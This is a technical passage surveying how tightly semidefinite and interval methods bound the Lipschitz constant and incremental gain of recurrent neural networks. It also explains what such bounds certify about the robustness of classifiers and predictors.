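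A result by Scaman and Virmaux suggests how much freely chosen slopes can matter in wide networks. Each activation layer sits between two weight matrices, and a change grows most when the output direction that the first matrix amplifies most lines up with the input direction that the second amplifies most. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so with all slopes equal to 1 their overlap is close to zero. If we can choose the slopes to keep only the positive terms in the overlap, it approaches 1/π, or about 0.32. An actual run would reach this value only if its on-off pattern fit both directions.

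Another approach ties each slope to the value that determines it. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020) do this in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* by describing the derivative of ReLU exactly. The slope must be 0 or 1 and match the sign of the neuron's input. They call the free-slope description "a lot coarser". They studied feedforward networks and measured input changes by their largest entry instead of their energy. For a random network with 80 inputs and one layer of 80 neurons, their method gave a bound of 2.68, while an earlier method with free slopes gave 4.68. Random sampling gave a lower bound of 1.86.

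These figures do not isolate the effect of free slopes, because the two methods also differ in how accurately they solve the resulting maximisation. For a sparser network with two hidden layers, the free-slope method gave 0.29 in a version that needs more computation and 0.56 in one that needs less. A low-computation version of the exact-slope method gave 0.50. The free-slope maximum for this network was therefore at most 0.29, so 0.56 was at least about 1.9 times that maximum.

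### One storage function for all pairs of runs

Waitman and colleagues illustrate the limits of a single quadratic storage function with a lightly damped oscillator, which has input u and output x₁:

ẋ₁ = −0.1x₁ + x₂,  ẋ₂ = −k x₁ − 0.1x₂ + u.

The stiffness k is 5 in one region of the state space and 1 in the other. This system provably has no quadratic storage function of the state difference. A piecewise quadratic one gives a reported upper bound of 5.005 on the incremental gain.

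That figure cannot hold for all inputs. An input applied to both runs can switch them between the regions at chosen times, so that the stiffness is 5 while a small difference in x₁ moves towards zero and 1 while it moves away. Despite the damping, the difference then grows about 1.8-fold every half oscillation, so the incremental gain is infinite and no storage function can give a finite bound.

If we lower the stiffness of 5 to 1.6 and let it change at x₁ = 0, the worst pattern of stiffness changes multiplies the difference by about 0.96 per half swing, so the gain is finite. Inputs can produce every pattern in a real run, so letting the stiffness vary freely between 1 and 1.6 does not loosen the bound. But no quadratic storage function exists, so a program restricted to such functions gives no bound. A storage function with different quadratic pieces for different directions of the difference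 can prove a finite bound.

Waitman and colleagues use piecewise quadratic functions, with a separate formula for each pair of regions that the two runs can occupy. The formulas agree at the boundaries. A formula depends only on the difference between the two states when both runs are in the same region, but it can depend on both states when the runs are in different regions. The function can therefore take account of where the runs are, information that the slope restriction discards.

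A ReLU recurrent network is also piecewise linear, so the idea applies in principle. But two runs of a network with n neurons have up to 4ⁿ pairs of on-off patterns, so the number of matrices soon becomes unmanageable. The method would also need changes, because a discrete-time run can jump between regions without touching their common boundary, and the active region depends on the current input as well as the state.

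### Multipliers and input limits

The fixed-size program uses the same multiplier at every step. We saw from the averaging argument for unrolled programs that this loosens the bound for short sequences but has almost no effect when we bound the whole output of a long one.

The method also uses the same multiplier for every pair of runs, and longer sequences do not remove this restriction. Multiplier weights that work well when one group of neurons is active may work badly when another is, so the solver has to find a compromise. Treating neurons jointly can reduce this looseness, as it did in the small feedforward example, where the bound fell from 1.2528 to the exact value, 1.1817.

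If the inputs stay within known limits, the slope range of 0 to 1 may be wider than necessary. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026), which bounds the sensitivity of a network that models a power grid, cites earlier work in which narrower slope ranges tightened such bounds significantly. The benefit depends on the activation. A ReLU neuron whose input cannot change sign is linear, with its slope fixed at 0 or 1, but a tanh neuron's maximum slope remains 1 whenever its input range includes zero.

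Separate slope limits for each neuron cannot express that two neurons are never active together. In the positive–negative network above, either neuron can be on or off for inputs between −1 and 1, so each keeps slope limits of 0 and 1 and the bound doesn't improve.

### The three-tank experiment

Hamelbeck and Schiffer made the most direct measurement of how loose the bounds are for trained recurrent networks. They simulated three water tanks in a row, each with its own inflow and draining into the next at a rate proportional to the square root of its water level. They trained 100 tanh networks to predict the three levels from the three inflows, using 700 simulated sequences of 100 steps for training and 300 for validation.

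The paper compares the RNN-SDP bound on the last output with two lower bounds for every sequence length from 1 to 100. The first lower bound comes from drawing ten million random input sequences with values between −1 and 1 and adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001. The second comes from gradient ascent on both the input and the change to it, from five random starting points. All the published curves are averages over the 100 networks.

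For sequences of length 1, the certified bound was less than 1% above the best value from gradient ascent. The gap widened with length and settled at about 30%. Both the bounds and the gradient-ascent values fell over roughly the first ten steps and then levelled off, as the effect of the starting state faded. In the worst cases found for 100 steps, the two input sequences were the same until near the end. Random sampling always found lower values than gradient ascent, and the difference grew with length.

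Limiting the inputs gave an average reduction of 1.1%. The reduction grew with sequence length, from 0.8% for lengths up to 10 to 1.2% for lengths from 10 to 50 and 1.3% for longer sequences.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer think that errors from propagating ranges and local slope limits probably caused the 30% gap, and that the search was good enough. But the version without input limits propagates no ranges, and its gap was about as large. A constant multiplier or a storage function can't be responsible either, because RNN-SDP has separate weights for every neuron and step and uses no storage function. The remaining possible causes are free slopes, the remaining loss in the second stage, and an incomplete search.

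Free slopes would fit the pattern. At length 1, the starting state can be any vector. If W is invertible, a suitable starting state can give every neuron any input, so every combination of tanh slopes occurs. From the second step on, the previous state lies between −1 and 1, and only three inflows are available to control all the neurons. With more than three neurons and nonzero biases, it may be impossible for all of them to be on the steep part of tanh at once. Limits on individual neurons would not capture this restriction, which may be why they improved the bound so little.

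We could test this explanation simply by running gradient ascent on the slopes, letting each vary between 0 and 1, and comparing the result with the certified bound. If the two nearly agree, the second stage has loosened the bound very little. Scaman and Virmaux used a search of this kind to maximise over the slopes of one feedforward layer at a time, and it came within 1% of the optimum whenever they could compute it exactly. No one appears to have tried this on a recurrent network.

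The 30% figure comes from networks trained until the norm of W was below 1, a condition that already guarantees a finite gain. It is little evidence about networks trained without that condition, for which the program may have no solution. Even a norm below 1 does not guarantee a tight bound, since the positive–negative ReLU network with a = 0.4 has a norm of 0.8 and a looseness of 6. The figure is also an average over 100 networks, so individual networks could have much larger gaps.

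The experiment also measured the last output, so its result doesn't carry over to the incremental gain. In the positive–negative network with a = 0.4 and a common starting state, the bound on the last output of a long sequence is 3.33 and the true sensitivity is 1.09. The bound is therefore loose by a factor of about 3, half the factor for the incremental gain. Revay and colleagues did test the incremental gain, and gradient ascent found gains between 58% and 92% of the bound they prescribed in training, but they had trained their networks to satisfy the inequality itself.

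### Interval arithmetic and bisection

Guo, Li and Farjudian (2023), in *Validated Computation of Lipschitz Constant of Recurrent Neural Networks*, bound the Lipschitz constant without a semidefinite program. They calculate with intervals instead of single numbers. From a range for every network input, they compute a range for each activation's input, then for its slope, and finally for every entry of the matrix of derivatives. The largest matrix norm that these ranges permit is a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant over that region of inputs. The method then splits regions in half and repeats the calculation, which tightens the bound and shows where in the input domain the network is least robust.

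ReLU has no derivative at zero, so the method uses Clarke's generalised gradient, which is a set of slopes. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that at zero this set is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

The following function shows what splitting can achieve:

f(u) = ReLU(u − 0.1) − ReLU(−u − 0.1),  for u between −1 and 1.

The first neuron is active above 0.1 and the second below −0.1, so the two are never active together and the Lipschitz constant is 1. The semidefinite program gives a bound of 2. Interval arithmetic also gives 2 over the whole range, because either neuron may be active there. Splitting the range at zero leaves only one neuron that can be active in each half, and the interval bound drops to the exact value of 1.

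If we replace both 0.1s with zero, the two neurons switch at the same point. Any region that contains u = 0 then allows both slopes to be anything from 0 to 1, so the bound stays at 2 however often we split. Coincidences like this are unusual in trained networks, and a more common problem is the number of regions. The tank networks receive 300 numbers over 100 steps, and halving the range of each one once would produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ regions.

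Hamelbeck and Schiffer call the bounds of Guo and colleagues tight and consider the method most valuable for short sequences with few inputs. They note that it assumes a fixed starting state. No published experiment appears to compare the two methods on the same networks. For feedforward networks, *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) reduces the error within each region by replacing plain intervals with tighter bounds, and shows that an earlier interval method is a looser special case of its own method.

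More computing time can tighten the interval bound, but that bound holds only for inputs of a fixed length from a bounded set. The bound from the fixed-size semidefinite program holds for all inputs of any length, but more computing time does not tighten it once the solver has reached the optimum.

### Why no efficient method is always tight

Scaman and Virmaux proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is at most a given number. A recurrent network whose recurrent weights are zero (W = 0) applies such a network separately at each step, so its incremental gain equals that Lipschitz constant. Computing the incremental gain exactly is therefore NP-hard. Solvers can approximate the optimum of a semidefinite program in polynomial time, so unless P = NP, no refinement that keeps the program at polynomial size can make the bound exact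 for every network.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that approximating the Lipschitz constant of a network with two hidden layers within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, this means that no bound computable in polynomial time can be guaranteed never to be more than, say, ten times too high. The result carries over to recurrent networks, because one group of neurons can act as the first layer and a second group, which reads the first group's previous outputs, can act as the second.

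The difficulty lies in recognising networks whose output never changes. For example, let

h¹_t = ReLU(u_t),  h²_t = ReLU(−h¹_{t−1}),  y_t = h²_t.

The first neuron is never negative, so the second neuron is always off from the second step on, and the true gain is zero. The program returns 1, so the ratio of its bound to the true gain is infinite. A method guaranteed to be within some factor of the true gain would have to return zero for every network whose gain is zero and a positive number for all others. Deciding whether the gain is zero is easy for this two-neuron network, but it is NP-hard for networks with many neurons.

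Removing the first source of slack doesn't make the problem easy. In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) study networks without biases that add up the outputs of one ReLU layer. For these networks the free-slope maximum equals the true Lipschitz constant, yet deciding whether it reaches a given threshold is still NP-complete. It can be approximated efficiently when there are few inputs and the accuracy is fixed. Known methods take time that grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted relative error, and the exponent grows with the number of inputs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, under a standard complexity-theoretic assumption, no deterministic method can keep that exponent fixed as the number of inputs grows.

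These theorems concern the worst case over all networks, so the bound for a particular network may still be exact, as it was for the two-neuron network with nonnegative weights. For small feedforward networks, we can measure the looseness by computing the Lipschitz constant exactly. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several exponential-time algorithms for this, including the mixed-integer linear program from *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020). Applied to a recurrent network unrolled to a fixed length, such an algorithm would give the exact constant for that length, which is only a lower bound on the incremental gain.

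## What a bound certifies about classifiers and predictors

Suppose that a classifier has read a whole sequence and that its top score leads the next one by m. For another class j to overtake the winning class c, the difference between their scores has to change by at least m. That difference can change by at most √2 ‖Δy_T‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since it is the product of Δy_T with a vector whose only nonzero entries are 1 and −1. The last output's change is in turn at most γ‖Δu‖, because its energy is part of the energy of all output changes. The decision therefore cannot change as long as

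√2 γ ‖Δu‖ < m.

The certified radius is m/(√2 γ), which is about 1.06 when m = 3 and γ = 2. The radius limits the ℓ2 norm of the input change over the whole sequence and does not depend on the sequence's length.

The factor √2 comes from the smallest output change that can produce a tie. If the scores are 5, 2 and 1, lowering the first by 1.5 and raising the second by 1.5 makes those two equal, and this change has norm 3/√2, or about 2.12. Luo and colleagues prove the same kind of certificate for other norms. The factor is 1 if we measure a change by the sum of its entries' absolute values, and 2 if we measure it by its largest absolute entry. Each version needs a Lipschitz constant in its own norm, which the semidefinite program does not supply.

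*Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) derives a similar radius for recurrent classifiers, using the largest norm of the matrix of derivatives instead of γ. γ can replace that norm because it is an upper bound on it.

We solve the program once, and each certificate then takes a single run of the network to find m. The certificate doesn't cover changes larger than the radius. It also doesn't show that the decision is right, since a misclassified sequence with a large lead has a large certified radius too.

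We can often enlarge the radius by bounding the score difference directly, replacing C in the program with its row for class c minus its row for class j. The new bound is never above √2 γ, because doubling P, Λ and γ² in the old solution gives a feasible point of the new program. It can be much smaller if all scores share a term, such as the overall strength of the signal, which cancels in the difference. A classifier with five classes needs ten such programs, one per pair.

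### Small changes at every step

Sensor noise usually affects every step. If each input changes by at most ε, the total change over T steps can have norm up to ε√T, so the certificate applies only if ε√T < 1.06. In *R2DN*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) trained recurrent classifiers that read an image one pixel at a time, so even small images become long sequences. The table uses m = 3 and γ = 2 with their sequence lengths and two others.

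| Sequence | Steps | Certified change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat recording | 200 | 0.075 |
| Handwritten digit (MNIST) | 784 | 0.038 |
| Small photograph (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 0.033 |
| Long sensor record | 10,000 | 0.0106 |

The guarantee per step therefore shrinks as sequences get longer, although γ does not depend on length. A change of 0.0106 at each of 10,000 steps has the same ℓ2 norm as a single change of 1.06, and the certificate has to cover an attacker who puts the whole change into the last few steps. The worst cases Hamelbeck and Schiffer found for long sequences were of this kind.

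For noise spread over the whole sequence, the certified bound can be far larger than the actual change in output. In the one-neuron network with a = 0.5, changes of at most ε per step move the last output by less than 2ε, however long the sequence is. At T = 10,000, the bound γε√T is 200ε.

Without the factor √T, γε bounds the change in the last output for one neuron, but not in general. The two-neuron ReLU network with W = (0.5, 2; 0, 0.5) has an incremental gain of 8.47. If both neurons stay active, input changes of size ε, with a suitable direction at each step, can move the last output by about 9.1ε, which is more than 8.47ε.

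### Averaging the scores

One way to remove the √T is to base the decision on the average of the scores over all steps. The change in the average is at most the average size of the changes, which is at most their root mean square. Therefore

‖Δȳ‖ ≤ √((‖Δy_1‖² + … + ‖Δy_T‖²)/T) ≤ γ ‖Δu‖/√T ≤ γε.

The decision is now safe while √2 γε < m. With m = 3 and γ = 2, each step may change by up to 1.06, even over 10,000 steps.

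Here m is the lead in the averaged scores, which may be smaller than the lead at the end. If the lead grows steadily from 0 to 3 as the evidence comes in, its average is 1.5 and the radius per step drops to 0.53. We could average over only the last k steps, which leaves out the uninformative early scores but multiplies the bound on the change by √(T/k). Averaging over the last quarter of the sequence therefore halves the radius for a given lead.

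The averaging has to happen outside the certified network, because a neuron that keeps a running sum has a = 1 and so has infinite incremental gain. Dividing by T at the end makes the effect of a change small again.

### Letting old changes fade

If the decision must depend on the last output, we can use a storage function that shrinks. Suppose that V satisfies

V(Δh_t) ≤ ρ V(Δh_{t−1}) + κ² ‖Δu_t‖²  and  ‖Δy_t‖² ≤ V(Δh_t),

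with ρ below 1. Two runs from the same state start with V = 0. If no input changes by more than ε, applying the first inequality T times gives

V(Δh_T) ≤ κ²ε² (1 + ρ + … + ρ^{T−1}) ≤ κ²ε²/(1 − ρ).

The last output therefore changes by at most κε/√(1 − ρ), for every T.

We already have such an inequality for the one-neuron network with a = 0.5, namely Δh_t² ≤ Δh_{t−1}²/2 + 2Δu_t². Here ρ = 0.5 and κ² = 2, so the bound is 2ε. It is exact, because a constant input change of ε produces a state change that approaches 2ε while the neuron stays active. A classifier with these values of ρ and κ and a lead of 3 can tolerate an input change of 1.06 at every step.

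For larger networks, a small change to the gain program finds V. We require

```
|  −ρP      WᵀΛ        0    |
|  ΛW     P − 2Λ      ΛU    |   ⪯  0      and      CᵀC  ⪯  P
|  0        UᵀΛ      −κ²I   |
```

and minimise κ² for a fixed ρ. The product ρP would make the problem non-convex if both were unknown, so we try several values of ρ and keep the one with the smallest κ/√(1 − ρ). The choice matters. In the one-neuron example, ρ = 0.3 gives a bound of 2.93ε and ρ = 0.8 gives 2.70ε, compared with 2ε at the best value, 0.5.

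Whenever the strict gain LMI has a solution, this program has one for some ρ < 1, by the same argument we used to derive contraction from that LMI.

With ρ = 1, the first inequality sums to ‖Δy_T‖² ≤ κ²‖Δu‖², which bounds the change in the last output by the total change in the input. For the one-neuron network, the smallest κ is 1.15, the exact sensitivity of the last output of a long sequence, whereas the incremental gain is 2. Using 1.15 instead of 2 raises the certified radius for a lead of 3 from 1.06 to 1.84. This is the better certificate for changes concentrated in a few steps, and it still requires only one semidefinite program for all sequence lengths.

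*Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input* (2022) also combines fading with a limit on the effect of each new input, but it uses the lengths of differences instead of a quadratic storage function. If the state difference shrinks by a factor λ at each step and a new input change adds at most κ times its size, the state difference never exceeds κε/(1 − λ). This fails for the two-neuron network in its original units, since W can stretch a vector by a factor of 2.12. After the change of units used earlier, λ is 0.74 and κ is 5, so the last output changes by at most 19.1ε, about twice the true worst case of 9.1ε.

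### What a predictor's bound covers

A predictor produces a useful output at every step, so the incremental gain measures its sensitivity directly. Dividing both sides of the definition by T and taking square roots gives, for two runs from the same state,

root-mean-square output change ≤ γ × root-mean-square input change.

If γ = 2 and the sensor noise has a root mean square of 0.05, the forecasts change by at most 0.1 in root mean square, however long the record is. Different starting states add an offset to the energy, but its contribution to the mean square is divided by the record length T and approaches zero as T grows.

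A single forecast can change by much more than the root mean square change. If the root mean square change over 10,000 steps is 0.1, one forecast could change by 10 while the others stay the same. An engineer who needs a limit for each forecast can use the shrinking storage function instead.

Neither bound limits the error against the true signal. A model that always predicts zero has an incremental gain of zero, and its forecasts are useless. Manchester and colleagues keep the two apart in their F-16 results, with the test error on one axis and the sensitivity on the other. What we can say, by the triangle inequality, is that

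error with noisy inputs ≤ error with clean inputs + γ × noise,

with all three measured in root mean square. The first term on the right has to come from test data, and measuring it on one set of recordings proves nothing about another.

Models with the same Lipschitz bound can have very different errors. In *LipSSM*, Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model, each with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound of 10, to imitate the system x_t = αx_{t−1} + u_t, y_t = tanh(x_t) over 100 steps. One was their own model, which stacks linear recurrent layers with activations between them. The other was a convolutional model, whose output depends only on a limited window of recent inputs. At α = 0.9, the recurrent model had a normalised mean squared error of 0.0031, while the best convolutional model had 0.43.

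A bound can also be too small, because an accurate model of a process that strongly amplifies input changes must amplify them strongly too. Yoshino and colleagues chose a bound of 10 because the system with α = 0.9 has a gain of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose we had trained a predictor with γ = 4 instead. Take two inputs that differ by 1 in norm and whose true outputs differ by nearly 10. The predictor's outputs for them differ by at most 4, so its two errors must add up to nearly 6, and at least one of them is about 3 or more. More training data cannot remove this error.

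The guarantee also assumes that the inputs come from outside the model. Some predictors forecast many steps ahead by feeding their own outputs back in as inputs. A disturbance then passes through the model repeatedly, and with γ = 2 it could double each time. The feedback loop needs its own bound, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* gives a method that can provide one.

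### Delays, insertions and deletions

The ℓ2 norm compares two sequences position by position, which suits sensor noise but not timing errors. If a recording contains a single spike of height 1 that arrives one step late, one input falls by 1 and the next rises by 1. This change has norm 1.41, which is outside the radius of 1.06, though a cardiologist might not notice the delay.

A delay changes a slow signal less than a fast one. For a sine wave of amplitude 1 and period 100 steps, recorded for 200 steps, the certificate covers a one-step delay, which changes the signal by 0.63 in norm, but not a two-step delay, which changes it by 1.26.

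Inserting or deleting an item shifts everything after it, so the change can be large in norm, and the two sequences no longer have the same length. Contraction offers a different guarantee. Suppose an extra item appears k steps before the end. Both runs then read the same last k items, starting from different states, so the difference between their states shrinks. In the one-neuron tanh network with a = 0.5, two states are never more than 2 apart, so after 20 common steps they differ by at most 0.000002.

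This argument does not depend on what happened before the last k steps, so it covers deletions, delays and complete replacement of the earlier sequence. But a network that forgets this quickly can't base its last output on an event early in the sequence.

For text, Luo and colleagues describe the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. The LipsLev method trains convolutional text classifiers whose scores change by a limited amount per edit, so the top score's lead over the next gives a number of edits that cannot change the decision. The energy-based program offers no such guarantee because its inequalities always compare the two runs at the same step.

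### Words as inputs

A network that reads text first replaces each token (a word or word fragment) with a vector of numbers called an embedding. The incremental gain describes what the network does after this step, so replacing one token changes the input by the distance between the old and new embeddings. If k tokens are replaced with synonyms whose embeddings are each 0.5 away from the originals, the input changes by 0.5√k. A radius of 1.06 therefore covers any four such replacements but not five. If most pairs of embeddings are more than 1.06 apart, most replacements of even one token fall outside the radius.

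A user can learn very little from the radius alone. We could double all embeddings and halve U without changing any output of the network. This would halve γ and double the radius, but it would also double the distances between tokens, so the certificate would cover the same replacements.

The certificate also covers every vector between the embeddings, although no text can produce one. When there are few possible replacements, it may be better to try them all. A text with 200 words and ten synonyms for each has 2,000 versions with one replaced word, and running the network on all of them gives an exact answer. With two replaced words there are about two million versions, and a bound becomes more attractive.

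### One bound for every input

The certificate divides every sequence's lead by the same γ, which comes from the most sensitive pair of inputs, although many sequences are much less sensitive. For example, the network h_t = tanh(0.5 h_{t−1} + u_t) has incremental gain 2. Suppose it reports an alarm whenever its last output is above 0.5. With a constant input of 2, the output settles at 0.986, which is 0.486 above the threshold. There is only one score, so the factor √2 does not apply, and changing each input by at most ε changes the last output by at most 2ε. The global bound therefore certifies changes of up to 0.24 per step.

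The true limit on input changes is much higher. If every input stays between 1 and 3, the output never falls below 0.895 once it has settled, so the alarm stays on. This certifies changes of up to 1 at each step. In that range the slope of tanh is at most 0.20, which lowers the gain from 2 to 0.22.

To use a local bound, we choose a region around the sequence and then bound the gain for all inputs in that region. The certified radius is the smaller of the region's size and the radius that follows from the local gain. A larger region raises the first but usually lowers the second, so finding a good size takes several attempts. Luo and colleagues warn that CLEVER, a popular method that estimates local Lipschitz constants from sampled gradients, gives no formal certificate.

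Hamelbeck and Schiffer gained only about 1% from input limits, but they used one wide range around zero for all sequences. Narrow ranges around individual sequences could help more, especially where many activations are far from their steepest part. This would require a separate semidefinite program for each sequence, while the global bound needs only one for the whole test set.

### Certified accuracy

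Researchers usually summarise a classifier's certificates by its certified accuracy at a given size of change. This is the share of test examples that the classifier gets right and whose certified radius exceeds that size. It cannot exceed the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

A limited search found no published certified accuracies for recurrent classifiers based on bounds on the incremental gain. Barbara and colleagues come closest. Their recurrent networks combine a linear system with a feedforward network of Lipschitz constant at most 1, and they give formulas that guarantee any chosen bound on the incremental gain. But their image classifiers guarantee only contraction, and they report ordinary test accuracy. They leave a comparison of Lipschitz-bounded models to future work. A classifier with an incremental gain of at most γ would need a lead of about 4γ to certify its prediction against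 a change of 0.1 in every pixel of a handwritten digit.

In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues used their semidefinite bounds to obtain robustness guarantees for feedforward classifiers. The closest result for time series is by Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform*. They trained convolutional networks to sort heartbeats into five classes and tested them on 13,245 recordings. The first four columns of the table give their results, averaged over five networks of each kind. The L2 penalty discourages large weights. The last column gives the lead a sequence would need for the certificate to cover a change of norm 0.1.

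| Network | Test accuracy | Certified Lipschitz bound | Lower bound from search | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 94.9% | 147 | 28.3 | 20.8 |
| L2 penalty, weaker | 92.4% | 45.7 | 13.2 | 6.5 |
| L2 penalty, stronger | 90.6% | 33.9 | 10.2 | 4.8 |
| Prescribed bound of 50 | 94.7% | 45.3 | 15.1 | 6.4 |
| Prescribed bound of 10 | 90.0% | 9.85 | 4.06 | 1.4 |
| Prescribed bound of 5 | 84.8% | 4.99 | 2.20 | 0.7 |

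Prescribing a bound of 50 lowered the certified bound by more than two thirds and the accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. We can't work out certified accuracies from these figures, because a certified radius depends on the ratio of lead to bound, and the figures do not include the leads. For example, dividing all scores by ten would divide both the Lipschitz bound and every lead by ten, leaving every certified radius unchanged. The networks with smaller bounds may likewise have smaller leads.

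Pauli and colleagues instead measured robustness with an attack, a gradient-based search for the input change that does the most damage. As the permitted change grew, the networks with prescribed bounds of 10 and 50 stayed more accurate than the unconstrained and penalised ones. Manchester and colleagues report a similar result for non-recurrent networks that recognise handwritten digits. Under attacks of norm 5, networks with a Lipschitz bound had an error of around 15%, while the others misclassified about half of the images or more. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on certified accuracy, since no valid certificate can cover an example whose classification the attack changes. An example that is still classified correctly under attack may lack a certificate because the bound is loose or a better attack would succeed.
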